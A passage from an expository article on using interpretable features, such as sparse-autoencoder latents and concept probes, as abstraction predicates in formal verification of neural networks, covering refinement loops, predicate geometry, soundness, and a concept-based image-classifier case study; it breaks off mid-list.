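# Interpretable features as abstraction predicates for verifying neural networks

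## What is an abstraction predicate, and why do neural networks lack them?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system never does what its specification forbids. The proof covers every possible input, not only the ones someone thought to test. Hardware designers adopted the approach first and software developers later, and since about 2010 researchers have worked on extending it to neural networks.

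A real program has far too many possible states for a verifier to examine one by one. Verifiers therefore track a few facts that matter to the property being checked and ignore everything else. Each fact is a predicate, a yes-or-no statement about the program's state, such as "the file is open" or "x is less than y". An abstraction predicate is one that a verifier uses to build a simpler model of the program. If the proof fails because the model is too simple, the verifier adds a predicate and tries again.

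Programmers write conditions such as "if x < y" into their code, and many of these can serve as predicates. A trained neural network contains no ready-made predicates that a person would recognise, because an automatic procedure sets its weights and no weight carries a label such as "pedestrian". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, use tools (chiefly sparse autoencoders and concept probes) to look for directions in a network's internal numbers that seem to stand for human concepts. Whether these directions, called features, could replace the missing predicates is an open question.

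### Abstraction and soundness

The state of a program consists of the values of all its variables and the place in the code that execution has reached. Two 32-bit integers alone have 2^64 possible combinations of values. An abstraction groups these concrete states into a smaller number of abstract states. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) defines it as a function h from the concrete states onto a smaller set, where two states d and e belong to the same group exactly when h(d) = h(e). The abstract model can step from group A to group B whenever some concrete state in A can step to some concrete state in B.

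Under this rule every run of the program has a counterpart in the abstract model, though the model may also have runs that the program cannot perform. So whatever is true of all runs of the model is true of all runs of the program. With M for the program, M′ for the abstract model, φ for the property and ⊨ for "satisfies", Clarke and colleagues prove that

M′ ⊨ φ implies M ⊨ φ.

The guarantee holds only if the property is a claim about all runs (not a claim that some run exists) and each basic statement in it has the same truth value for all the states in a group. An abstraction with this guarantee is called sound.

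The implication goes only one way. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, where the property to prove is that the light always returns to red. Suppose the abstraction keeps red separate and groups green and yellow as "go". Green can step to yellow, so the abstract model can step from "go" to "go" forever. The run red, go, go, go and so on violates the property, but no real run of the light matches it. It is a spurious counterexample, which arises because the abstraction is too coarse to prove the property.

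### Predicate abstraction and the refinement loop

Graf and Saidi (1997), in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, introduced the form of abstraction discussed here. The user picks a finite list of predicates, and two states belong to the same group when every predicate has the same truth value in both. A list of k predicates gives at most 2^k groups, even if the program has infinitely many states.

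To find out which states a group can reach in one step, the tool calls a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. For each predicate, the prover tries to prove that the predicate is true after the step from every state in the group, and then that it is false. If neither attempt succeeds, the abstract model allows both values. A weak prover therefore makes the abstraction less precise but never unsound. Each transition requires up to two proof attempts per predicate, which is a reason to keep the list of predicates short.

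Graf and Saidi left the choice of predicates to the user, but strongly advised taking them from the property and especially from the guards, which are the conditions under which the program's transitions may occur. One of their examples is the alternating bit protocol, a simple scheme for sending messages and acknowledgements. The property is that the list of received messages either equals the list of sent messages or lags behind it by one. Using only predicates from the guards, the tool submitted 34 implications to the prover and built an abstract graph of five states in 68 seconds. That graph was not precise enough to prove the property. Splitting the property itself into predicates did not help, but adding the predicate that the last message sent is the head of the list of sent messages did. A person had to come up with this predicate, although it is an ordinary statement about the program's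 own variables.

Clarke and colleagues automated this last part. Their loop, usually known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, runs as follows.

1. The verifier builds an initial abstract model.
2. It checks the property on the model. If the property holds there, soundness carries the result over to the program and the work is finished.
3. If the property fails, the check produces a counterexample, and the verifier tries to reproduce it on the real program. If it can, it has found a bug.
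4. If it cannot, the counterexample is spurious. The verifier refines the abstraction so as to exclude it, and goes back to step 2.

To build the initial model, the verifier collects the elementary comparisons in the program and the specification, and puts two states in the same group if every comparison gives the same result for both. For two variables x and y that range over 0, 1 and 2, the comparisons x = y, x < y and y = 2 sort the nine pairs of values into five groups. When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the verifier finds the shortest opening stretch of it that no real run matches and splits the last group in that stretch. Finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so Clarke and colleagues use a fast method that may add more groups than necessary. After three refinements, it found a subtle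 error in a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines that two existing model checkers had been unable to handle.

The loop always ends for finite systems like that one, at least for the class of properties that Clarke and colleagues consider. It is not guaranteed to end for programs in general. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002) prove in *Lazy Abstraction* that no algorithm can decide whether a finite set of predicates sufficient for a proof exists.

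### The lock example

Henzinger and colleagues also give the example that has become standard in teaching the subject. Its main loop, slightly simplified, is this:

```
do {
    lock();
    old = new;
    if (*) {
        unlock();
        new = new + 1;
    }
} while (new != old);
unlock();
```

The asterisk stands for a condition the verifier does not model, so the program may take the branch or skip it. Under the specification, the program must never call lock() while it holds the lock, or unlock() while it does not.

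The program is correct. If it takes the branch, it releases the lock and makes `new` one greater than `old`, so the loop repeats and calls `lock()` while the lock is free. If it skips the branch, it still holds the lock and `new` still equals `old`, so the loop ends and the last `unlock()` is legal.

Suppose the verifier tracks only the predicate "locked", the obvious choice given the specification. The abstract model then contains no information about new and old, so at the loop test it has to allow both outcomes whichever way the branch went. In one of its runs, the program takes the branch, releases the lock, leaves the loop and calls unlock() a second time. The verifier raises an alarm and tries to reproduce it. For the loop to end, new must equal old at the test, so new + 1 must have equalled old before the increment. But the program had just copied new into old, so the run requires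 new + 1 = new, which is impossible. The alarm is false, and the contradiction depends on the relation between new and old.

With "new = old" as a second predicate, both kinds of false alarm disappear.

| Path through the loop body | Tracking "locked" only | Tracking "locked" and "new = old" |
|---|---|---|
| Branch taken | Lock free. The loop may end, and the last unlock() then violates the specification. | Lock free, new ≠ old. The loop must repeat, and lock() is legal. |
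| Branch skipped | Lock held. The loop may repeat, and lock() then violates the specification. | Lock held, new = old. The loop must end, and unlock() is legal. |

Two yes-or-no facts are enough for a program in which new and old may take any integer value. And both facts were there in the text from the start. The functions lock() and unlock() test whether the lock is free or taken, and the loop condition compares new with old. The full program in *Lazy Abstraction* has a further part with a variable called got_lock, and there the search turns up the predicate "got_lock = 0", which again matches a condition in the code. (The method of Henzinger and colleagues tracks each extra predicate only in the part of the program that needs it, which saves a good deal of work.)

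The right predicate does not always appear word for word in the source. The proof for the alternating bit protocol needed one that came from neither the guards nor the property. But that predicate still used variables that a programmer had named and understood, and a neural network has no such variables.

### Networks and verification queries

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer holds a vector of numbers, its activation, and each number in that vector is the value of one neuron. If V₁ is the input, then the activation of hidden layer i is

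Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, Bᵢ is a vector of constants (the biases), and ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output layer uses the same formula without the ReLU. Training consists in adjusting the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The verifier must decide whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). Q describes the undesired outcome, so any such x is a counterexample, and if none exists, the desired property holds for every input that satisfies P.

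*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) gives a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). For x = 3, the hidden activation is (3, 0) and the output is 3. Let P be "x lies between −1 and 1" and Q be "y > 2". The query is to find an x that satisfies P and gives a y that satisfies Q. The largest output on that interval is 2, at x = −1, so the query has no solution and the property "y is at most 2" holds there.

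Larger networks are harder to verify because the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties. The usual benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. The inputs are the relative position, speeds and directions of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice, one of which is "clear of conflict". A typical property is that the network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away. P and Q are easy to write because engineers chose and named the inputs and outputs, but nobody named the 300 hidden neurons between them.

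### Merging and splitting neurons

Elboher and colleagues apply the refinement loop to neural networks by shrinking the network itself. They consider properties of the form "the output never exceeds c", to which many others reduce with a few extra neurons, and build a smaller network N′ whose output is never below that of N. If N′ never exceeds c, then neither does N. They first split each hidden neuron into up to four copies, without changing the network's output, so that each copy belongs to one of four classes. The class depends on whether the neuron's outgoing weights are positive or negative and whether raising its value raises or lowers the final output. Two neurons of the same layer and class can then merge into one. The merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights on each connection if a higher value raises the output, and the smaller if it lowers the output. Its outgoing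 weights are the sums of the old ones. Each merger raises the output or leaves it unchanged. In one example, two hidden neurons compute ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), with outgoing weights 8 and 4. The merged neuron computes ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) with outgoing weight 12, so at the input (1, 0) the output rises from 40 to 48.

If merging continues as far as it can, at most four neurons remain in each hidden layer, and the output of N′ may then be much too high. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 4, and at some input N gives 3 while N′ gives 5. That input is a spurious counterexample, so the algorithm takes one of the original neurons back out of its group. For each original neuron, it finds how much an incoming weight and the value at the spurious input differ from those of the merged neuron that now represents it. It multiplies the two differences and splits off the neuron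 with the largest product. The new network's output lies between those of N and N′, inclusive. In the worst case, splitting continues until N′ is N again, so the loop always ends if the underlying verifier does.

This often helps. With a limit of 20 hours per query, Marabou, an established network verifier, solved 35 of 90 ACAS Xu queries, and the version with merging and splitting solved 58. On 900 queries about robustness to small changes in the input, the version with merging and splitting solved only 805, while plain Marabou solved 893. On the queries that both solved, however, its median time was 0.026 seconds, compared with 15.07 seconds for plain Marabou.

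The groups, however, have no meaningful names. One of them might be "the neurons in layer 3 whose outgoing weights are positive and whose increase raises the output". This correctly describes the wiring, but not what the network has detected in its input. Later methods group neurons differently but no more meaningfully. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) adopts a method that merges neurons whose values lie within similar bounds, and widens the biases of the next layer into intervals to account for the resulting error.

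Merging also differs from predicate abstraction in that it groups the parts of a network rather than the states of a program. Predicate abstraction is closer to the method behind the leading verifiers, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) contrasts with merging. These verifiers keep the whole network and compute bounds on each neuron's possible values. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, they pick a neuron whose input z to the ReLU could be positive or negative and treat z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases. The statement "z ≥ 0 at this neuron" is either true or false for a given state of the network, so it divides the possible activations in two, just as "new = old" divides the states of the program. It is therefore a predicate by the strict definition, and refinement adds more predicates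 of the same kind.

So networks do have predicates, but not ones that mean something to a person. The choice of neuron is purely numerical. Li and colleagues prefer the neurons whose loose bounds contribute most to the spurious counterexample, and *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) ranks them by SHAP scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. Either rule may speed up a proof, but neither helps a person understand what the proof is about.

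### What predicates supply in software

A predicate in a program divides the states into useful groups. "New = old" splits an infinite set of number pairs into two groups that behave differently at the one place where it matters. Verifiers can also split a neural network's states by the sign of each neuron. This eventually gives an answer, because the network is a linear function and easy to analyse once every sign is fixed. But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 combinations of signs.

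Predicates also supply the vocabulary for a specification. The rule about the lock, for example, uses the predicate "locked". Specifications for ACAS Xu can be written directly in terms of its inputs. This doesn't work for a network that reads camera images. A property such as "if there is a pedestrian ahead, the output is not 'accelerate'" would require a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images with a pedestrian in them, and nobody knows how to write one. This probably explains some of the attention that robustness has received. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz observe that robustness is desirable for any network and can be formulated without a domain expert.

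Finally, predicates guide refinement. When the proof for the lock program failed, the contradiction pointed to a relation between two variables that the programmer had already written into the loop condition. When a proof about a network fails, the verifier has a spurious input and a ranking of neurons. It can split on the top-ranked neuron, but the ranking does not identify the distinction the proof was missing, which may not belong to any single neuron. In the lock program, "new = old" is a relation between two variables, and knowing the sign of each would not have saved the proof. Candidate features from sparse autoencoders and probes usually combine many neurons, which is one reason to consider using them as predicates.

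## How can a learned feature be turned into a predicate?

A feature can be present to different degrees, but a predicate is either true or false, so a verifier computes a number that measures how strongly the feature is present and compares it with a threshold. The formula for that number depends on the tool that found the feature, and the formula determines how hard the predicate is to use in a proof.

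### Directions instead of neurons

Predicates about single neurons mean little to a person because many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) bases its search for better units on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions.

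As a rough illustration, a layer with two neurons and activation h can represent three features with directions d₁ = (0.71, 0.71), d₂ = (−0.97, 0.26) and d₃ = (0.26, −0.97), which lie 120 degrees apart. The first neuron is positive when only the first or only the third feature is present, and the second neuron is positive when only the first or only the second is, so the sign of neither neuron identifies the first feature. The sign of the dot product d₁ · h does, since it is positive if only the first feature is present and negative if only one of the others is. The scheme depends on few features being present at once, because d₁ · h falls to half its value for the first feature alone when the first two are present at equal strength, and to zero when all three are.

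### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find such directions in a large sample of activations, without labels. Its first half, the encoder, computes a score aᵢ for each latent and applies a ReLU to it:

aᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ,  fᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ).

Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Training adjusts the vectors wᵢ, dᵢ and c and the numbers bᵢ so as to minimise the average of

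‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖).

The first term is the squared length of the residual h − ĥ. The second penalizes the size of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of this kind, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or part of a word). One latent in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

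The penalty also makes active latents smaller than they should be, and a plain ReLU lets weak, accidental scores through. Suppose a latent's score is about 3 when its feature is present and about 0.5 when it is absent. ReLU keeps the 0.5. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes it, but also turns the 3 into 2.5. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with the JumpReLU autoencoder, in which each latent has its own learned threshold θᵢ. Scores up to θᵢ become zero, and higher scores stay as they are. The training penalty now depends on the number of active latents, not their size.

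In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Their largest autoencoder has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

A fixed k is wasteful if some tokens carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore keeps the m × k highest scores across a batch of m activations during training. In the paper's tests, some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, one fixed threshold for all latents replaces this selection. It is estimated by averaging the lowest positive value kept in each of a number of batches.

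JumpReLU autoencoders are common among public dictionaries. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses them from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, with one autoencoder of 16,384 latents for each layer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists public dictionaries with 16,000 to 262,000 latents.

### The shape of the predicate

A direction alone does not specify a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that people interpret a latent by looking at the examples that activate it, so that in practice its meaning depends on a set of examples. A predicate likewise picks out a set of activations. For latent i and a threshold τ of zero or more, the predicate is

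fᵢ(h) > τ.

In a ReLU autoencoder, the predicate is true exactly when wᵢ · h + bᵢ > τ. This condition defines a half-space, the region on one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). In a JumpReLU autoencoder the condition is wᵢ · h + bᵢ > max(θᵢ, τ), which also defines a half-space, as does the condition for a BatchTopK latent after training. These conditions depend only on the encoder. The decoder vector dᵢ, which Templeton and colleagues call the feature direction, need not equal wᵢ.

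Preprocessing can make this flat boundary curved. Templeton and colleagues multiply all activations by the same constant, which leaves the boundary flat. Gao and colleagues instead subtract from each activation the mean of its entries and then scale the result to length 1. If u is the activation just before scaling, the condition w · u/‖u‖ > τ is equivalent to w · u > τ‖u‖, whose boundary is a cone unless τ is zero.

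In a TopK autoencoder, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. For example, suppose k = 2 and three latents A, B and C have the scores h₁ + h₂, 3h₁ and 3h₂.

| Activation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Latent A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 4 | 3 | 9 | active |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 9 | 3 | active |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 6 | zero |

The score of A is 4 every time, yet A is active at (1, 3) and (3, 1) and inactive at their midpoint. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the region where A is active is not convex. Every half-space is convex, so no threshold on a single direction can describe this region.

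Specifying which k of the n latents are active amounts to k(n − k) linear inequalities, each requiring an active latent to score higher than an inactive one. Together, these inequalities define a convex polyhedron. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the region where latent i is active is the union of these polyhedra over all sets of k latents that include i. With 16,384 latents and k = 32, each polyhedron has 523,264 inequalities (many of them probably redundant), and there are far too many polyhedra to list. A solver can instead use a yes-or-no variable for whether each of the other latents scores higher than latent i, and require that fewer than k of them do, but this adds 16,383 variables for one predicate.

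If a fixed threshold replaces the competition between latents in a trained TopK autoencoder, every latent again gives a half-space. Gao and colleagues made this change for reasons unrelated to verification. Reconstruction was as good as with TopK at the same average number of active latents, as long as that number stayed below the k used in training.

The active region may have a different shape in newer designs. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replace the ReLU with a trainable ratio of two polynomials in the latent's score. A latent is active where the numerator is positive. Their numerator has degree 9 and can change sign up to nine times, so the active region may consist of several parallel slabs with gaps between them.

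A predicate's shape affects whether a verifier can answer a query exactly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) restates the standard result that it can if the network and the conditions on its input and output are all piecewise linear, meaning made of flat pieces. Otherwise the verifier has to work with bounds that enclose the true values. A half-space predicate adds one linear inequality to the query, and its negation adds the opposite inequality. TopK predicates are also piecewise linear, but they have so many pieces that an exact answer may take too long to compute.

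Half-spaces take little computation, but a single half-space cannot isolate every concept. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from the rest of the data exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept's activations does not touch the smallest closed convex region around all the others. If the predicate requires several latents to be active at once, it is enough that no other activations lie in, or arbitrarily close to, the concept's own convex region. A cluster surrounded by other clusters satisfies this weaker condition but not the first. A concept whose activations form a ring around other data satisfies neither.

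Predicate abstraction is more flexible, however, because an abstract state also records which predicates are false, and a verifier can treat several states as one case. For example, four half-spaces can together enclose the data in the middle of the ring. The concept then consists of all states in which at least one of the four predicates is false.

### Probes and concept directions

A concept probe gives the same kind of predicate with less machinery. A researcher collects activations from inputs with and without a named concept and fits a classifier to them. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a = w · h + b. This probability exceeds p exactly when

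w · h + b > ln(p/(1 − p)).

This is a half-space, and for p = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero. A concept activation vector is the vector w of such a linear classifier. It is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the side with the concept. It gives only a direction, so it needs a threshold before it can serve as a predicate.

A researcher training a probe starts with a named concept and looks for a matching direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces directions that someone then has to name. Gao and colleagues combine the two approaches. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they fit a separate logistic probe to each latent's score and keep the probe that predicts the answer best. The result is a threshold on a single latent, chosen because it matches a named concept on labelled data.

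*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) obtains concept directions for an image classifier without labelling any images. It uses CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The vector for the concept "metallic" is the average of CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The classifier's activations h lie in a different space, so the paper also fits a map Mh + e that carries them into CLIP's space. The strength of a concept with vector q is the cosine of the angle between Mh + e and q.

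The condition "cosine > τ" would usually describe a cone. But their basic predicate compares two concepts, for example "wheels more than ears":

(Mh + e) · q₁ / (‖Mh + e‖ ‖q₁‖) > (Mh + e) · q₂ / (‖Mh + e‖ ‖q₂‖).

The length ‖Mh + e‖ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a linear inequality in h. The comparison therefore defines a half-space in the classifier's own activation space.

### Layers and token positions

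An image classifier like this one has a single activation at that layer. A language model has one activation per layer for every token, and a sparse autoencoder processes each separately. The complete predicate is therefore "latent i exceeds τ at layer l and token position t". For a text of 100 tokens, a dictionary of 16,384 latents at a single layer yields about 1.6 million candidate predicates, even with one threshold per latent.

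A position number means little, because one extra word at the start of the text shifts every token after it. So most useful statements will be about at least one position or all of them. "The latent exceeds τ at some position" is a union of half-spaces, one for each position, in the combined space of all the activations. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* measures latents at the last token only, which is simpler and, in that study, separated the test conditions from their baselines more cleanly than averaging over all tokens.

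A language model's attention layers contain a softmax, which uses exponentials, so the model is not piecewise linear even when the predicates are half-spaces. A verifier therefore has to use bounds whatever the shape of the predicates.

### A proof with two hidden neurons

A very small network can show how such predicates enter a proof. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.2. The hidden activation is h = ReLU(x), applied to each coordinate, and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. The claim that y > 0.1 is true because ReLU leaves these inputs unchanged, so y = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.2.

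Suppose the verifier keeps only the bounds 0 and 1 on h₁ and h₂, and the truth values of h₁ > 0.5 and h₂ > 0.5. This gives four abstract states.

| h₁ > 0.5 | h₂ > 0.5 | An input that leads to this state | An activation in this state that violates the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.7), with y = −0.1 |
| true | false | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.55, 0.5), with y = 0.05 |
| false | false | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.4), with y = −0.3 |
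| false | true | none | irrelevant |

All three reachable states contain violations, so the proof fails. But the violations are spurious. The only input that could produce the activation (0.6, 0.7) is (0.6, 0.7) itself, which the input condition excludes because x₁ − x₂ is −0.1.

Adding the predicate h₁ − h₂ > 0.1 proves the claim and lets the verifier drop the first two predicates. Every permitted input makes the new predicate true, because x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.2, and every activation that makes it true gives y > 0.1. This predicate is the claim's weakest precondition at the hidden layer, meaning the least restrictive condition on h that guarantees the claim. It is a single half-space because y is a linear function of h. With more ReLU layers between h and the output, it would generally be a union of polyhedra.

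Thresholds on single neurons could also have proved the claim, but that would have taken 38 predicates instead of one predicate about a combination of neurons. With thresholds at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95 for each neuron, the abstract states become squares so small that none contains both a reachable activation and a violation.

A learned dictionary will rarely contain the weakest precondition, but a similar direction may be good enough. For example, a latent might have the score h₁ − 0.9h₂. With a threshold of 0.1, the proof fails because the activation (0.6, 0.55) passes with a score of 0.105 but gives an output of only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.19, the proof succeeds. The predicate is true for every permitted input, since their scores are all at least 0.2. Because h₁ is at most 1, a score above 0.19 also requires h₂ to be below 0.9. The output equals the score minus 0.1h₂, so it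 is more than 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.1. The proof works with a slightly wrong direction because the inputs guarantee a difference of 0.2 while the claim requires only 0.1. If that gap were narrower, the direction would have to be closer to the weakest precondition's.

### When soundness depends on the autoencoder

None of this depended on what h₁ − h₂ stands for, and the general argument doesn't depend on what the predicates stand for either. The abstract state s(h) is the list of truth values of all the predicates at activation h. The verifier finds a set S of abstract states that includes s(h) for every activation h a permitted input can produce. It then checks that all activations in each of these states lead to acceptable outputs. If the check succeeds, every permitted input leads to an acceptable output, because its activation h belongs to the state s(h), which is in S.

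The argument requires that the verifier evaluate the predicates on the network's true activation and that S include every state that a permitted input can reach. The verifier must therefore include any state it cannot prove unreachable, as Graf and Saidi's tool did. Recording the states that occur on a sample of test inputs would not be enough.

Turning a feature into a predicate does not involve the decoder, so the abstraction is sound even though the autoencoder may reconstruct activations very badly. Even a random direction gives a sound predicate, though probably a useless one.

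Reconstruction error can make a proof unsound when the code replaces the activation. The replacement simplifies the analysis, since a few dozen active latents are easier to reason about than thousands of neurons, but the verifier then analyses a modified network in which the later layers receive ĥ instead of h. Suppose an autoencoder for the small network above has one latent per neuron, and its sparsity penalty has shrunk both, so that ĥ = 0.8h. The modified network's output is 0.8(h₁ − h₂), which never exceeds 0.8, so a verifier can correctly prove that it stays below 0.9. But in the original network, the input (1, 0) gives y = 1. To make the proof valid for the original network, the verifier must add a bound on the residual that holds for every permitted input. Here each coordinate of the residual lies between 0 and 0.2, so the output can be as high as 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the verifier can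 no longer prove that it stays below 0.9.

A wrong label has a different effect, which depends on whether the predicate appears in the theorem. Suppose a latent labelled "pedestrian" also responds to lampposts. If the predicate is only an intermediate step, as h₁ − h₂ > 0.1 was, the finished theorem relates inputs to outputs and doesn't contain the label. The mistake may confuse someone who reads the proof, but it doesn't affect the result. The mistake is more serious if the predicate appears in the theorem, as in "whenever the pedestrian latent exceeds 2, the output is not 'accelerate'". This may well be true of the latent, but a reader will take it for a statement about pedestrians. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own method, which they call "sound only with respect to the interpretation given to the predicates".

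A proof of this second kind is still formal, but the step from "this latent exceeds 2" to "there is a pedestrian" is informal, and no verifier checks it. Software verification has a similar gap, since a variable called "locked" might not correspond to the state of any lock. But a programmer chose that name and wrote the lines that set the variable, and anyone can read them. The evidence for what a latent means is a set of examples on which it was active.

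### How many features a verifier can track

Each sound predicate can double the number of abstract states, even when it contributes nothing. Using all 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary would give up to 2^16384 states, or about 10^4932. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula, 2^n for n latents, for the number of regions on which a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder is linear. For TopK, it counts one region for every choice of k latents out of n, which comes to about 3 × 10^99 for k = 32 and n = 16,384. These are upper limits, because some combinations cannot occur when there are more latents than dimensions (three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, not eight). But the true numbers are still far too large for a verifier to go through.

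Sparsity is of limited help because a proof has to cover unusual text as well as ordinary text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses autoencoders in which only 10 to 20 latents are active on average, so only a tiny fraction of the possible states occur on ordinary text. But nothing in the design of a JumpReLU autoencoder limits how many latents an unusual input can activate. A TopK autoencoder limits this number for every possible input, but its regions are much harder to handle.

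A verifier can avoid listing the states by testing one predicate at a time, as Graf and Saidi's tool did. With up to two proof attempts per predicate, computing a single abstract transition over the full dictionary would still take up to 32,768 calls to a network verifier.

A person or a program therefore has to pick a few predicates from the dictionary. The lock program needed two predicates. There are about 4 × 10^35 ways to pick ten latents out of 16,384, and each of the ten also needs a threshold.

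## What has been proved with concept predicates so far?

The systems described here get a short list of predicates either from a person who names the concepts beforehand or from an algorithm that looks for neurons whose values are associated with a particular output. None takes its predicates from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Mangal and colleagues made the fullest attempt with named concepts. Their comparison "wheels more than ears" appeared above as an example of a half-space.

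### The Con_spec language

Mangal and colleagues write their properties in a small specification language called Con_spec, which has two basic statements. The first, predict(c), is true of an image if the classifier scores class c highest. The second, the strength predicate con₁ > con₂, is true if con₁ is more strongly present in the image than con₂. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these into longer statements.

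The shorthand hasCon(con) means that the concept con is stronger than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this would allow each image only one concept, since "wheels" and "metallic" cannot each be stronger than the other. In practice, con is therefore compared only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image, and someone has to decide in advance which concepts are irrelevant.

Two of the paper's examples are

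hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

The first is the usual form of a safety requirement: if the image contains certain things, the network must respond in a certain way. The second goes from the output back to the concepts. For example, whenever the network predicts "truck", its activation must contain more of "wheels" than of "ears", so that the prediction is right for the right reasons. All the published results have the second form. Mangal and colleagues also tried properties of the first form, such as hasCon(ears) ⇒ ¬predict(truck), but left the results out for lack of space. Proving a property of the second form would not show that the network recognises every truck.

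### Concept directions for an image classifier

The case study uses RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes. People have marked each photograph for the presence or absence of 18 attributes, such as "wheels", "hairy" and "long". The classifier is a ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers. Its encoder turns an image into an activation h of 512 numbers (the embedding), and its head, a single linear layer, turns h into ten class scores. The network classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly.

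For each concept direction, Mangal and colleagues pass dozens of captions through CLIP's text encoder. They fit the affine map Mh + e on the training images by minimising the average squared distance between its output and CLIP's vector for the same image. On the test images, the map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors (R² = 0.786).

The attribute labels only determine which comparisons to expect. An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons, such as metallic > tail. The ten classes give 522 in total. Most of the truck comparisons held on nearly all truck images in the test set, except those involving "text". For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images.

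### The query and its solver

To prove predict(c) ⇒ con₁ > con₂, the solver looks for a violation, which is an activation that the head assigns to class c although con₂ is at least as strong as con₁. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two concept vectors scaled to length 1, and let A_k and b_k be the head's weights and bias for class k. The solver then looks for an h that satisfies

- lowᵢ ≤ hᵢ ≤ highᵢ for each of the 512 coordinates,
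- (A_c − A_k) · h + b_c − b_k ≥ 0 for each of the nine other classes k,
- (Mh + e) · (u₂ − u₁) > ε,

and makes ε as large as possible. The first condition confines h to a box, the second makes c the predicted class, and the third says by how much the strength predicate fails. Every condition is linear, because the head has no ReLU and the length of Mh + e cancels out of the comparison. SCIP, an off-the-shelf optimisation program, solves each query in a few seconds. If it finds no violation, the property holds everywhere in the box.

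The box is necessary because most activations do not correspond to any meaningful image, and the property fails on many of these for reasons of no interest. Ideally the region would contain the activations of all realistic images and nothing else, but nobody knows how to describe that set mathematically. Mangal and colleagues try three substitutes, each of which takes a set of images and records the smallest and largest value of every coordinate:

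- one box per class, from all images that the network assigns to the class;
- one box per class, from only those images that it assigns to the class correctly;
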